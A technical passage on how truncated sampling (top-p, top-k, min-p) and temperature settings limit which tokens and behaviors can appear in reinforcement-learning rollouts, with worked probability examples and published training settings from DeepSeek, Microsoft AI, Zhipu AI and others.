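A different question is how many complete outputs a cutoff removes. Let Z_t be the retained mass at position t. The truncated sampler's probability for a whole output is the product of its rescaled token probabilities, as *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) sets out. For an output y that uses only kept tokens, this gives

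q(y) = π(y) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_n)

where π(y) is the probability of the same output under full sampling. Multiplying both sides by the Z terms and summing over all such outputs gives R, the chance that a full-support rollout never uses an excluded token:

R = average of (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_n) over truncated rollouts

Suppose a cutoff removes 0.5 percent of the probability at every position of a 10,000-token output. Then R is 0.995^10,000, or roughly 2 in 10^22. The following table gives illustrative values of R for other losses and lengths, again assuming the same loss at every position.

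| Probability removed per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% | about 10^−22 |
| 4% | 1.7% | about 10^−18 | about 10^−177 |

The setting p limits the probability removed at each position to 1 − p, but it doesn't limit the share of whole outputs removed to 1 − p. Top-p 0.95 may remove 4.9 percent at one position and 0.001 percent at the next. For 10,000 tokens, the setting guarantees only that R, the share of whole outputs kept, is at least 0.95^10,000, or about e^−513, which is too small to be a useful bound.

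Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* that setting a token-level top-p does not make the total variation distance 1 − p for complete responses. This distance is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no overlap. Here it equals 1 − R, because every output that survives the cutoff gains probability and every other output loses all of it.

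The distinction matters for their training method, which needs an average over the outputs of a frozen model. If they estimate that average from truncated rollouts, some of the error comes from having too few samples and some from the cutoff, and drawing more samples reduces only the first kind. They therefore draw these samples at temperature 1 with top-p set to 1.

An assumption that a cutoff removes 0.5 percent of the probability is not extreme, but the right number depends on the model, the cutoff and the stage of training. *VERPO* (2026) provides one comparison, though its figures are for a set of tokens used in a training loss, not a sampling cutoff. In a model with a billion parameters, the set held an average of roughly 150 to 170 tokens per position. The tokens outside the set had a combined probability that averaged between 0.7 and 4.1 percent, depending on the task, and these averages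 had fallen to between 0.1 and 0.4 percent by training step 200.

Cutoffs remove more from ordinary human writing. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran five open models over stories, news and encyclopedia articles and checked whether each cutoff would have kept the token the writer chose. Top-p 0.95 kept an average of 211 tokens, which held 96 percent of the probability, and excluded 4.7 percent of the writers' choices. Top-k with k = 50 excluded 8.1 percent. A floor that dropped every token below a probability of 0.0003 kept only 91 tokens on average but excluded 4.2 percent, so a cutoff that keeps more tokens doesn't always exclude fewer of the writers' choices.

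If each token independently had a 4.7 percent chance of being excluded, only about one 256-token passage in 225,000 would contain no excluded tokens. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn against this kind of inference because exclusions can depend on one another. An exclusion rate for human prose also doesn't transfer directly to reasoning traces, where the model writes the context itself and is often nearly certain of the next token.

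The dependence can have a large effect on R. Suppose the cutoff removes nothing at any position in half of the truncated rollouts, but removes 1 percent of the probability at each of 10,000 positions in the other half. The average loss per token is still 0.5 percent, but R is now about 50 percent instead of 10^−22, because all the loss falls on one group of outputs. Calculating R therefore requires multiplying the Z values within each rollout before averaging across rollouts, and the average loss per token is not enough.

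### When a behavior disappears

A tiny R means almost no full-support rollout would have passed the cutoff unchanged. If the cutoff removes 0.5 percent of the probability at each token, a 10,000-token rollout contains 50 excluded tokens on average, and any one of them rules out that exact text. Most of the 50 may be unusual word choices that the truncated sampler can replace without changing the answer.

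A cutoff removes a behavior only if every wording of it contains an excluded token. Suppose a behavior has 1,000 wordings and the cutoff blocks 999 of them. If the sampler produces the remaining one with a probability of 0.0001, it will still appear about 800 times in 1,000 batches of 8,192 outputs. If the cutoff blocks that wording too, the sampler will never produce the behavior as long as the nucleus stays the same.

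A cutoff can make a surviving behavior more common. Suppose the behavior starts with a token of probability 0.02 at an uncertain position, and the kept tokens there hold 96 percent of the probability. Rescaling then raises the token's probability to 0.0208. The behavior may also become more common if the cutoff blocks alternatives that lead elsewhere. Because R counts only exact texts, we can't use it to determine how often a truncated sampler will show a given behavior.

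A cutoff can remove many wordings at once, though, so their chances of surviving are not independent. If a position has only one token in its nucleus, the cutoff removes every continuation that starts with a different token, including those made entirely of ordinary words. Dia (2026), in *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning*, argues that small changes in the set of available tokens can compound over thousands of steps into different reasoning and different answers. For example, a model may be able to write a proof by contradiction, but it will produce one only if a token that begins one survives the cutoff at some position.

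A long output probably contains many positions where a change of method could begin. The high-entropy words that Wang and colleagues found, such as "suppose" and "however", are natural ways to begin one, and top-p tends to keep more tokens where entropy is high. By contrast, a cutoff may remove every chance to deliberately miscopy a digit from the previous line. If the correct digit has a probability above 0.95 every time the model copies the number, top-p 0.95 excludes every wrong digit every time. The behavior could then survive only in another form, such as rewriting the calculation so that the number appears in a less predictable place.

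Top-k is more likely to remove a behavior that depends on a particular content word than one that depends on function words such as "the" and "of". In a separate test with three GPT-2 models, Garcés Arias and colleagues found that top-k with k = 50 excluded 24.4 percent of content-word tokens in human text, but only 2.7 percent of function-word tokens. A behavior that needs a specific technical term could therefore be harder to reach than the overall exclusion rate suggests, unless a more common word would do.

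It is difficult to show that a cutoff has removed a behavior from long outputs. A researcher could collect rollouts sampled without the cutoff that contain the behavior and check whether each one passes the cutoff, but almost all long rollouts would fail because of some unrelated word. Sampling with the cutoff on is a better test. A single appearance proves that the cutoff still allows the behavior, but if the behavior never appears in many samples, the cutoff may block every way of producing it, or the ways that remain may be very rare. To tell these cases apart, the researcher would have to search for a wording made entirely of tokens the cutoff keeps, for example by forcing the model to start the behavior at the positions where its nucleus contains the most tokens.

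## What does a higher temperature add, and what does it cost?

A higher temperature lets a model produce outputs it otherwise couldn't only with certain cutoffs. Without a cutoff, it just makes unlikely tokens more common. It also flattens the token distribution at every position, including the many where the model's confidence was justified, so there are fewer successful rollouts to reinforce.

### When temperature changes what is possible

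Temperature doesn't change which tokens are possible under plain softmax or top-k. With top-p it can add tokens, but only if the software applies it before the cutoff, as vLLM does. Raising the temperature lowers the combined probability of the most likely tokens, so top-p may need more tokens to reach p and never needs fewer. The three-token example, with temperature applied first, gives:

| Temperature | A | B | C | Top-p 0.95 keeps | Min-p 0.05 keeps | Top-k 2 keeps |
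|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 98.27% | 1.39% | 0.34% | A | A | A, B |
| 1.0 | 90.00% | 7.00% | 3.00% | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| 1.2 | 84.90% | 10.11% | 4.99% | A, B | A, B, C | A, B |
| 1.25 | 83.65% | 10.84% | 5.51% | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B |

At T = 1.2, A and B have a combined probability of 95.01 percent, just above the 0.95 cutoff, so top-p excludes C. At T = 1.25 their combined probability falls to about 94.5 percent, and top-p keeps C. The chance of sampling C jumps from zero to about 5.5 percent, and a group of 64 rollouts would contain it about 97 percent of the time. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) used the same cutoff in training, with rollouts sampled at T = 1.0 and top-p 0.95, without top-k.

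When temperature is applied before min-p, a min-p setting of 0.05 keeps every token whose original probability is at least 0.05^T times the top token's. That fraction is about 1/6 at T = 0.6, 1/20 at T = 1 and 1/36 at T = 1.2. C is 30 times less likely than A, so min-p starts to keep it at about T = 1.14, a lower temperature than top-p requires.

The two cutoffs can differ much more when the tail is long. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.97 and 300 other tokens have 0.0001 each. At about T = 1.06, the top token falls below 0.95 and top-p 0.95 starts to admit tail tokens. Min-p 0.05 excludes them all until about T = 3.06. If a single token held the remaining 0.03 instead, it would enter at about T = 1.18 under top-p and T = 1.16 under min-p. With top-p, a small rise in temperature can therefore admit more tokens first at positions with many very unlikely tokens, which aren't necessarily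 the positions with a good alternative.

### How much more often an unlikely token appears

Suppose the top token is r times as likely as some other token at T = 1. At temperature T it is r^(1/T) times as likely, so the other token's odds against the top token change by a factor of

r^(1 − 1/T)

Suppose a token is 900 times less likely than the top token at T = 1. At T = 1.2 it is only about 290 times less likely, roughly a threefold gain. At T = 0.6 it is about 84,000 times less likely, roughly a ninetyfold drop. The token's odds relative to the top token therefore differ by a factor of about 290 between T = 0.6 and T = 1.2, both common settings.

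Temperature changes the odds of rarer tokens by a larger factor. The twentieth most likely opening in the Gemma model described earlier was about 3 million times less likely than the first. Without a cutoff, T = 1.2 multiplies its odds by about 12, which would raise its expected appearances in 1,000 batches from about 3 to about 36. T = 0.6 divides its odds by about 21,000, so the opening would practically never be sampled, even though its probability stays above zero.

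A moderate increase in temperature is still unlikely to produce behavior that needs several rare steps. The earlier behavior with two steps of probability 0.00001 each would appear an expected 0.0008 times in 1,000 batches. T = 1.2 makes each step about 7 times as likely and the pair about 46 times as likely, but this raises the expected number of appearances to only 0.04.

### The cost at confident positions

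The same factor applies to bad tokens. Suppose the top token at some position has a probability of 99.99 percent, and 1,000 bad tokens share the other 0.01 percent equally. Each bad token is about 10 million times less likely than the top one. The table shows how often, without a cutoff, the sampler draws a bad token at one such position, and how often it draws none in 1,000 such positions.

| Temperature | Poor token at one position | No poor token in 1,000 positions |
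|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0000002% | over 99.99% |
| 1.0 | 0.01% | 90% |
| 1.1 | 0.04% | 65% |
| 1.2 | 0.15% | 23% |
| 1.5 | 2.1% | under one in a billion |

A model can often recover from a poor token. If every poor token ruined the answer, a model that solves a question 5 percent of the time at T = 1 would solve it about 1.3 percent of the time at T = 1.2. The chance that a group of 8 rollouts contains at least one success to reinforce would fall from 34 to 10 percent.

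A top-p cutoff of 0.95 would remove the poor tokens in every row, because the top token still has about 98 percent of the probability at T = 1.5. Combining a high temperature with top-p can therefore add variety at uncertain positions while still excluding poor tokens at positions where one token dominates. However, the cutoff also excludes any good token that is rare at those positions.

Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, work out how these gains and losses combine for a particular output. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to temperature is

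d/dT log π_T(a) = −(1/T²) × (z_a − average z)

where z_a is the token's logit and the average weights each logit by its current probability. A higher temperature therefore helps tokens whose logit is below this average and hurts tokens above it. Dang and colleagues also show that the log-probability of a whole output is concave in 1/T. For most outputs, the probability rises with temperature up to a single peak and then falls. An output made only of top-ranked tokens is an exception, since raising the temperature always makes it less likely.

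For example, a correct answer might start with a token 900 times less likely than the top choice, followed by 1,000 of the confident positions above. Compared with T = 1, the model is about 33 percent more likely to produce this exact answer at T = 1.1 but about 21 percent less likely at T = 1.2. The probability peaks near T = 1.10. Above that, the model samples the rare first token more often but completes the answer less often.

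Measured success rates can show a similar rise and fall. *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026) studies a language model that plans physical actions by generating several candidates and scoring them. The model's success rate rose from 52.6 percent at T = 0 to 60.0 percent at T = 1.25, then dropped to 47.0 percent at T = 2. At high temperatures the candidates were so poor that choosing the best one no longer helped.

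A higher temperature doesn't reliably increase the number of problems a model can solve either. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, already trained with reinforcement learning, 256 attempts at each of 120 AIME problems. With top-p at 0.95, the model solved 58.25 percent of them at T = 0.4, 61.40 percent at T = 0.6 and 59.10 percent at T = 0.8. The last two scores differ by only about three problems, and the test didn't go above 0.8. The choice of which tokens to sample randomly may matter more than the overall amount of randomness. A hybrid of the base and trained models reached 67.50 percent by sampling from the base model wherever the two agreed and taking the trained model's top token wherever they disagreed.

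### One training temperature for a whole run

Training adds another effect, because the model's distribution changes as it learns from the rollouts. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared three training temperatures for a 7-billion-parameter model. The NVIDIA researchers first fine-tuned the model on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. They then trained it on mathematics with GRPO, using 8 or 16 rollouts per question and one update per round. They tested every version at T = 0.6 on two years of AIME problems and two versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Scores are the average percentage of problems solved in a single attempt.

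| Training temperature | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 62.0 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 43.8 |
| 0.6 | 64.6 | 52.4 | 50.1 | 45.6 |
| 0.85 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 52.1 | 47.1 |
| 1.0 | 65.3 | 56.7 | 51.6 | 45.7 |

The researchers also tracked temperature-adjusted entropy, the entropy of the next-token distribution after temperature is applied. At T = 0.6 it started near 0.15 and stayed below 0.2, which suggests the model explored little. At T = 0.85 it rose from about 0.26 to about 0.38. At T = 1.0 it started highest, at about 0.4, but fell to about 0.22. Based on several trials, Liu and colleagues recommend a temperature that keeps this entropy around 0.3. An entropy target can carry over between models better than a fixed temperature, because the same temperature leaves one model nearly certain and another quite uncertain.

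They attribute the weaker result at T = 1.0 to sampling that was too noisy at first. Early rewards were roughly 3 to 4 percent lower than at T = 0.85. They conjecture that these lower rewards pushed the model to favor what already worked, so it sharpened its distribution and lost the extra variety. A model can always undo a higher temperature by sharpening its distribution. For example, multiplying every logit by 1.2 exactly cancels T = 1.2.

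The evidence for this explanation is limited. Before training, the model scored 62.0 percent on AIME 2024 at T = 0.85 and 61.2 percent at T = 1.0, so the difference in answer quality was small. After training, scores at the two temperatures differed by 2.3 points on AIME 2024 but only 0.1 on AIME 2025. The evidence against T = 0.6 is stronger, because that temperature gave the lowest score on all four tests.

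We also can't tell from these scores whether the better temperature led the model to new solutions, because accuracy in a single attempt can rise when the model finds something new or when it repeats a known solution more reliably. The share of problems solved within many attempts is more informative, particularly when compared with the same model's share before training. Liu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning improved this share over the fine-tuned model, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of temperature.

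### Different temperatures within and across rollouts

If a higher temperature does most of its harm at confident positions, an obvious remedy is to raise it only at uncertain ones. Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*. Their sampler keeps a running list of recent entropies and uses a higher temperature at positions whose entropy is in the upper part of that list, and a lower one at all others.

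The method raised single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 to 23.5 percent, compared with 18.0 percent for DAPO training at a fixed T = 1.0 and 17.5 percent at T = 1.2. On AIME 2025, accuracy was 11.5 percent, compared with 9.9 percent at T = 1.0 and 10.6 percent at T = 1.2. But the model trained with this method solved only 40.5 percent of AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 51.7 percent for training at T = 1.0, 53.3 percent at T = 1.2, and 44.4 percent for the untrained model. On AIME 2024, all four models solved between 54.8 and 57.4 percent within 256 attempts.

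Zhuang and colleagues attribute the drop to stronger exploration, which they say spread probability over more solution paths and made the model lose some less likely solutions. A simpler explanation fits the results at least as well: the model became more reliable on some problems it could already solve and stopped solving others. The test has only 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3 and 40.5 percent is about four problems, and chance may also have contributed.

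In another experiment, rollouts of the same question used different temperatures. A single temperature for all rollouts worked acceptably only below about 1.4, but a mixture of T = 1.0 with 1.8, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 matched the best single-temperature result of about 0.56. Replacing the four high temperatures with values from 2.8 to 3.1 still gave 0.51. The rollouts at T = 1.0 probably supplied most of the useful successes, since the other temperatures were far above the range that worked alone. The result therefore doesn't show that the high-temperature rollouts discovered anything, though it does show that mixing protects a run against a badly chosen temperature.

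A milder mixture of temperatures gives better evidence of wider coverage. In Zhuang and colleagues' runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, fixed T = 1.0 gave the best single-attempt accuracy, while fixed T = 1.2 solved more problems within 128 attempts. Using both temperatures for each question solved more problems within 128 attempts than T = 1.2 alone, with single-attempt accuracy between those of the two fixed temperatures. Setting temperatures by token type worked well for the first 100 steps, but test accuracy then dropped sharply, even though training rewards stayed level with those of the T = 1.0 run. Zhuang and colleagues tested only models of this size.

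### Hot early, cool late

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Let it Calm*, set the temperature by position instead. They reason that early tokens choose the direction of an answer and later tokens fill in its details, so randomness does more good near the start. Their method, exploratory annealed decoding, uses the schedule

T_t = max(1 + T_max − e^(t/d), T_min)

where t is the token's position and d controls how fast the temperature falls. They usually set T_max to 1.2 and start training with d = 25. For models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, T_min is 0.1. A few tokens at the beginning stay at T = 1, so that the schedule doesn't disturb stock phrases or a restatement of the question.

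The high-temperature stretch is short at first. By the formula, with d = 25, the temperature falls to 1 after about 5 tokens and to 0.1 after about 19. Because d grows by 5 with each training step, by step 100 the temperature reaches these values after about 96 and 390 tokens. At T = 0.1, a token that was twice as likely as its rival at T = 1 becomes 1,024 times as likely. Early in training, the method therefore generates most of a long answer with almost no randomness, so it tests cooling late tokens as much as heating early ones.

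Yang and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on a set of 860,000 mathematics problems and compared the schedule with fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2. Both smaller models solved more test problems within 16 attempts when trained with the basic version of the schedule, and the advantage held for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with T_min raised to 0.8. With 16 rollouts per question in training, the advantage shrank but did not disappear. We would expect this if the schedule mainly makes a small number of rollouts more useful, because extra rollouts also raise the chance of finding a good answer at a fixed temperature.

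The schedule also improved majority voting, in which a model answers several times and the most common answer is taken as final, on Qwen models that had received no further training. This supports the schedule as a sampling method, but since it can improve answers without changing the model, the gains in training need not come from new behavior. The training comparison included no fixed temperature below 0.6, so a run at a constant T = 0.1 would help isolate the effect of the schedule's cool stretch.

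The argument for using a higher temperature on early tokens is only partly supported. Yang and colleagues cite an information-theoretic inequality to argue that average entropy falls with position, but it can also rise, as it does in a model that always starts with the same word and then has a free choice. Their measurements are better evidence, since average entropy did fall along the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and branching from early tokens gave more accurate majority votes than branching from late ones. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a dissertation that includes a later version of this work, also found that a model's effective number of continuations shrinks as its output gets longer. Inserting random outside tokens raised the number, but it then began to fall again. However, a long reasoning trace can still contain late decisions, and a schedule based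 only on position will lower the temperature for those too.

### Temperature as something to learn

Dang and colleagues also use rewards to choose the temperature for each training step from ten values between 0.6 and 1.5. After each round, they calculate how likely every rollout would have been at each of the ten temperatures, which requires no extra rollouts. A temperature gains credit if it would have made high-reward rollouts likely and loses credit if it would have favored low-reward ones.

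One method learns the rollout temperature during training instead of fixing it. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained this way for 200 steps with 8 rollouts per question, then tested on five mathematics benchmarks at T = 1. It solved 44.5 percent of problems in a single attempt and 63.8 percent within 8 attempts. Training at the best fixed temperature, 1.5, gave 42.6 and 62.1 percent. The learned temperature was around 1.3 early in training and gradually decreased.

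The method scores temperatures using rollouts it has already sampled, so it can't credit a temperature for a solution that no rollout contained. It learns which temperatures would produce more of the successes already found. Those temperatures may then lead to new solutions, but the method doesn't directly optimize for that.

In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) let the temperature change at each token. A small network uses the model's internal state to either keep the current temperature or set a new one between 0.6 and 1.5. The same rewards train this network and the language model. The table gives average results for two Qwen3 base models trained on the MATH dataset with 8 rollouts per question. Single-attempt accuracy covers six benchmarks, and success within 8 attempts covers three of them.

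| Training method | 1.7B, one attempt | 1.7B, within 8 | 4B, one attempt | 4B, within 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.19 | 49.93 | 22.38 | 59.63 |
| Fixed T = 0.6 | 27.72 | 57.70 | 37.63 | 67.97 |
| Fixed T = 1.0 | 28.88 | 56.06 | 38.50 | 68.44 |
| Fixed T = 1.2 | 29.36 | 59.58 | 39.60 | 68.17 |
| Annealed, 1.2 to 0.1 | 29.41 | 59.71 | 39.66 | 68.79 |
| Learned for each step | 28.28 | 59.38 | 38.83 | 69.21 |
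| Learned for each token | 30.47 | 61.79 | 40.91 | 73.50 |

In this comparison, annealing had almost the same single-attempt accuracy as a fixed T = 1.2. The method of Dang and colleagues scored below that fixed temperature on this measure for both models, although it had beaten every fixed setting in their own tests. Much of an adaptive method's benefit may therefore depend on the model, the data and how well the researchers tuned the fixed baseline.

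Learning a temperature for each token gave the best averages. With 8 attempts per problem on the 4B model, it led the next method by 4.29 points. That lead comes from solving two more AIME problems, two more from another competition called the AMC, and six more of the 500 MATH problems. Zhou and colleagues also let each method keep its own temperature strategy during testing, so the scores reflect both what the model learned and how well the sampler draws answers from it. Testing all the trained models with one common sampler and many more attempts would show more clearly whether any of them had learned new solutions.

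The learned temperatures partly support the hand-made rules. They were high on words such as "assume" and "consider" and low during calculations, much as in the rule based on token type. Averaged over many problems, they fell from the start of an answer to the end, as in annealing, but in individual answers they rose again at each change in the reasoning. Harder problems also received higher temperatures.

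### Branching instead of raising the temperature

Even a well-chosen temperature controls only one token at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), an overview of the field, describes temperature sampling as the most basic form of exploration, one that does not systematically encourage deeper exploration or exploration of different structures. Two rollouts may differ in wording, such as "compute" instead of "calculate", but follow the same solution to the same result.

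Tree-based rollouts are meant to make the solutions themselves differ. *Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts for Enhanced Trajectory-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version in which the rollouts for a question grow from a shared beginning. Each branch continues with its most likely token. The method adds a branch for an alternative token if that token's probability is above a fixed minimum and close enough to the top token's. After a set number of tokens, it deletes the new branch if its text is still too similar to the parent's. Once there are enough branches, ordinary sampling completes them.

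With a Qwen2.5 model of 3 billion parameters and GRPO, this raised single-attempt accuracy on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, from 65.9 to 70.9 percent, and success within 8 attempts from 73.9 to 77.4 percent. On a held-out set of mathematics problems, single-attempt accuracy rose from 24.1 to 28.4 percent, but success within 8 attempts rose only from 51.3 to 51.9 percent. The mathematics results suggest that the more varied groups mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve within a few tries. The Countdown gains are more likely to include newly solved problems, but 8 attempts are too few to show that the model couldn't have solved them before.

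While the tree is growing, its branching rule also acts as a cutoff. In the three-token example, B trails A by 83 percentage points and C trails it by 87. Unless the rule allows gaps that large, the tree continues with A alone, whereas full sampling at T = 1 would draw B or C 10 percent of the time. Xing and colleagues get more variety from the same number of rollouts by using them on likely alternatives that lead to different text. As a result, a good but very unlikely token is less likely to be sampled at these positions than under ordinary sampling.

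## Which sampling settings do published training runs use?

Whether a rare token can appear in training depends on the temperature, the cutoff and the number of rollouts, but few developers publish all three. DeepSeek and Microsoft AI have both used cutoffs to exclude unlikely tokens while training large reasoning models, but other researchers deliberately keep the whole vocabulary.

### Settings run by run

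*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model with reinforcement learning alone, while R1 also went through supervised fine-tuning and a second stage of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) covers a later DeepSeek model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026) describes a trillion-parameter model that was not trained on any reasoning traces before reinforcement learning.

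Two studies report more complete settings. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on simulated human preferences. In their study of stale rollouts, Yang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics.

| Training run | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | Rollouts per prompt | Maximum length (tokens) |
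|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 1 | Not listed | Not listed | 16 | 32,768, later 65,536 |
| DeepSeek-R1, first stage | 1 | Not listed | Not listed | 16 | 32,768 |
| DeepSeek-R1, second stage | 0.7 | Not listed | Not listed | Presumably 16 | Presumably 32,768 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Not listed | Used, value not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Not listed | 0.97 | Not listed | 128 | 8k, raised in steps to 128k |
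| Qwen3 30B (Yang and colleagues) | 0.95 | 1 (off) | −1 (off) | 16 | 32k |
| Gemma 9B (Asghari and colleagues) | 1, by definition | None | 5 | 16 in the online runs | Not listed |

"Not listed" means the developer's description of the training recipe gives no value. The value may still appear in a supplement or in released code.

The settings recommended for using a finished model can't fill these gaps, because they don't show how the model was sampled during training. NVIDIA, for example, recommends temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95 for running DeepSeek-V3.2. Settings for finished models also vary with the task. *GLM 5* reports using top-p 0.95 to test its model on a set of command-line tasks and top-p 1.0 on a set of cybersecurity tasks.

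In the three-token example, at temperature 1 without a cutoff, a group of 16 rollouts contains token C about 39 percent of the time, and a group of 128 about 98 percent. With top-p 0.97 at the same temperature, A and B together hold exactly 0.97, so the sampler keeps only those two, and C never appears even in a group of 128. If the software applied a temperature slightly above 1 before the cutoff, the sampler would keep C. Microsoft AI's recipe gives p to two decimals but no temperature, so we can't tell whether its run would have kept or excluded a token like C.

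Run length also limits what a run can reinforce. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on 512 outputs each, or about 5.3 million outputs in total. Without a cutoff, a behavior with a steady probability of one in 5.3 million per output would appear once on average during the run. Yang and colleagues sampled 4,096 responses in each of 544 rounds, or about 2.2 million in total.

Sampling a rare success also doesn't guarantee that training will use it. Microsoft AI first draws 16 responses to a problem and continues only if between 5 and 80 percent of them earn a positive reward. It then draws the rest of a group of 128 and keeps the problem only if the group's success rate is between 10 and 80 percent, which requires at least 13 successes. If the only approach that solves a problem appears in 1 percent of responses, the first 16 contain a success about 15 percent of the time, but 13 successes in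 128 are almost impossible. The filter would discard the problem, and any sampled successes would get no reinforcement there. The same approach could still gain probability on problems that the model solves more often.

Microsoft AI uses this filter because the model learns little from groups of rollouts with nearly identical results. For hard problems, Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of GLM-4.5, instead raised the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 512 in a later phase of training. It selected problems that the model had failed in all of 8 attempts but solved at least once in 512. If an average of one attempt in 512 succeeds, a group of 16 contains a success about 3 percent of the time, and a group of 512 about 63 percent.

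The two developers also set different limits on response length. Microsoft AI started at 8,000 tokens and doubled the limit repeatedly, to save compute while the model was still weak and seldom needed long reasoning. Zhipu AI trained at 64,000 tokens from the start and found that this worked better than raising the limit in stages. Unlike Microsoft AI's model, GLM-4.5 had already learned to write long answers in supervised fine-tuning, and a short limit may have made it unlearn this.

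If training raises a token's probability back above the cutoff, the sampler still can't produce that token until it gets the new weights. For R1, DeepSeek generated 8,192 outputs at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the sampler's weights stayed fixed for 16 updates. Microsoft AI sends new weights to the sampler after every 5 updates, but it accepts rollouts generated with weights up to 40 updates old. These delays are short compared with runs of thousands of steps, so they only postpone the token's return.

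### Sampling from five tokens

The Gemma study uses the tightest cutoff in the table, a top-k of 5. In earlier measurements on another model, the four most likely tokens held as little as half the probability at the most uncertain positions, so keeping five would still exclude a large share there.

Asghari and colleagues chose this setting to make responses more varied than they would be under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. They use greedy decoding to test the trained models, but during training they sample from five tokens because a human judge could not choose between two identical responses.

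In the online version of their method, the current model writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts. A simulator built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, compares two of the 16 chosen at random. The researchers use its choice to update a reward model, which scores all 16 responses. They then train the language model on the compared pair and on the pair with the highest and lowest scores. Their best variant selects responses using an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this variant matched conventional training on 200,000. The researchers extrapolate a thousandfold gain at a million comparisons. Both methods sampled from the top five tokens, so the comparison doesn't measure the cutoff's effect.

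One part of the method interacts with the cutoff. To stop performance from collapsing late in training, Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal. With full sampling, this constant would have no average effect on the logits. The update for logit j is proportional to 1[j = s] − π(j), which averages to zero when the sampler draws s from π. When it draws from a truncated distribution q, the average is

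q(j) − π(j)

This average is positive for every token the cutoff keeps and equals −π(j) for every token it excludes. In the three-token example with top-k at 2, the averages are +0.028 for A, +0.002 for B and −0.030 for C. If the trainer uses the full softmax, as the published update rule suggests, the constant tends to move probability into the top five tokens whatever the judge prefers. Training on selected pairs rather than random responses changes the size of this effect, as does a penalty that slows any departure from a running average of the model's earlier weights.

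### Temperatures that change during a run

DeepSeek lowered R1's temperature from 1 to 0.7 for the second stage because higher temperatures in that stage produced incoherent text. The stage lasted 1,700 steps and mixed reasoning problems with general instructions. In the three-token example, this change lowers C's probability from 3 percent to 0.75 percent, so the chance that a group of 16 samples contains C falls from 39 percent to 11 percent.

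Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a trillion-parameter model whose final training includes reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. According to a published summary of the paper, the temperature starts high and decays during training to shift the run from exploring to exploiting what it has found. The developers also limit the number of tokens in each response, with the limit depending on the type of task.

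When training GLM-4.5, Zhipu AI raised the temperature whenever the average reward stopped rising. It reasoned that a model's distribution sharpens during training, so a fixed temperature eventually leads to too little exploration. To limit noise, it tested the model at several temperatures on held-out problems and chose the highest one that reduced performance by no more than 1 percent.

The two schedules have different aims. Lowering the temperature during training is meant to make the model more reliable at the few approaches it settles on. Raising it is meant to delay that settling. For an unlikely token, the difference is largest late in the run, when the model is already confident. Lowering the temperature then makes the token even rarer, while raising it offsets some of the probability the token has lost. Neither schedule has a published comparison with a fixed temperature that shows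 whether it leads to more new solutions.

*TGRL* (2026), a research method, generates one group of rollouts at temperature 0.3 and an exploration group at 1.2. In tests on a 4-billion-parameter model, the researchers held the low temperature fixed and varied the high one from 0.8 to 1.6. The model learned fastest over the first 150 steps when the high temperature was 1.2. Higher values stayed competitive but needed more samples, and performance collapsed only when the two temperatures were too close together.

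Microsoft AI controls exploration by adjusting the clip on the probability ratio. The lower limit is 0.4, and the upper limit starts at 2.5. When the policy's entropy is below 0.3, the trainer raises the upper limit by 0.25 at the next step, to a maximum of 5. When entropy is above 0.3, the trainer lowers the limit again. A higher limit lets a rare token that led to a success gain more probability in a single update. Microsoft AI found that adjusting the limit worked better than adding an entropy bonus to the objective.

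Microsoft AI's entropy target of 0.3 matches the value that Liu and colleagues recommend reaching through the choice of temperature, but Liu and colleagues measure entropy after applying temperature, while Microsoft AI estimates it from sampled tokens. Microsoft AI's sampler never draws tokens from outside the nucleus, so loosening the clip can't reinforce those tokens either.

### What the software does by default

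When a paper gives a temperature but no top-p value, the run probably used the training software's default. Three widely used open-source libraries for this kind of training (verl, OpenRLHF and TRL) can all use vLLM to generate rollouts.

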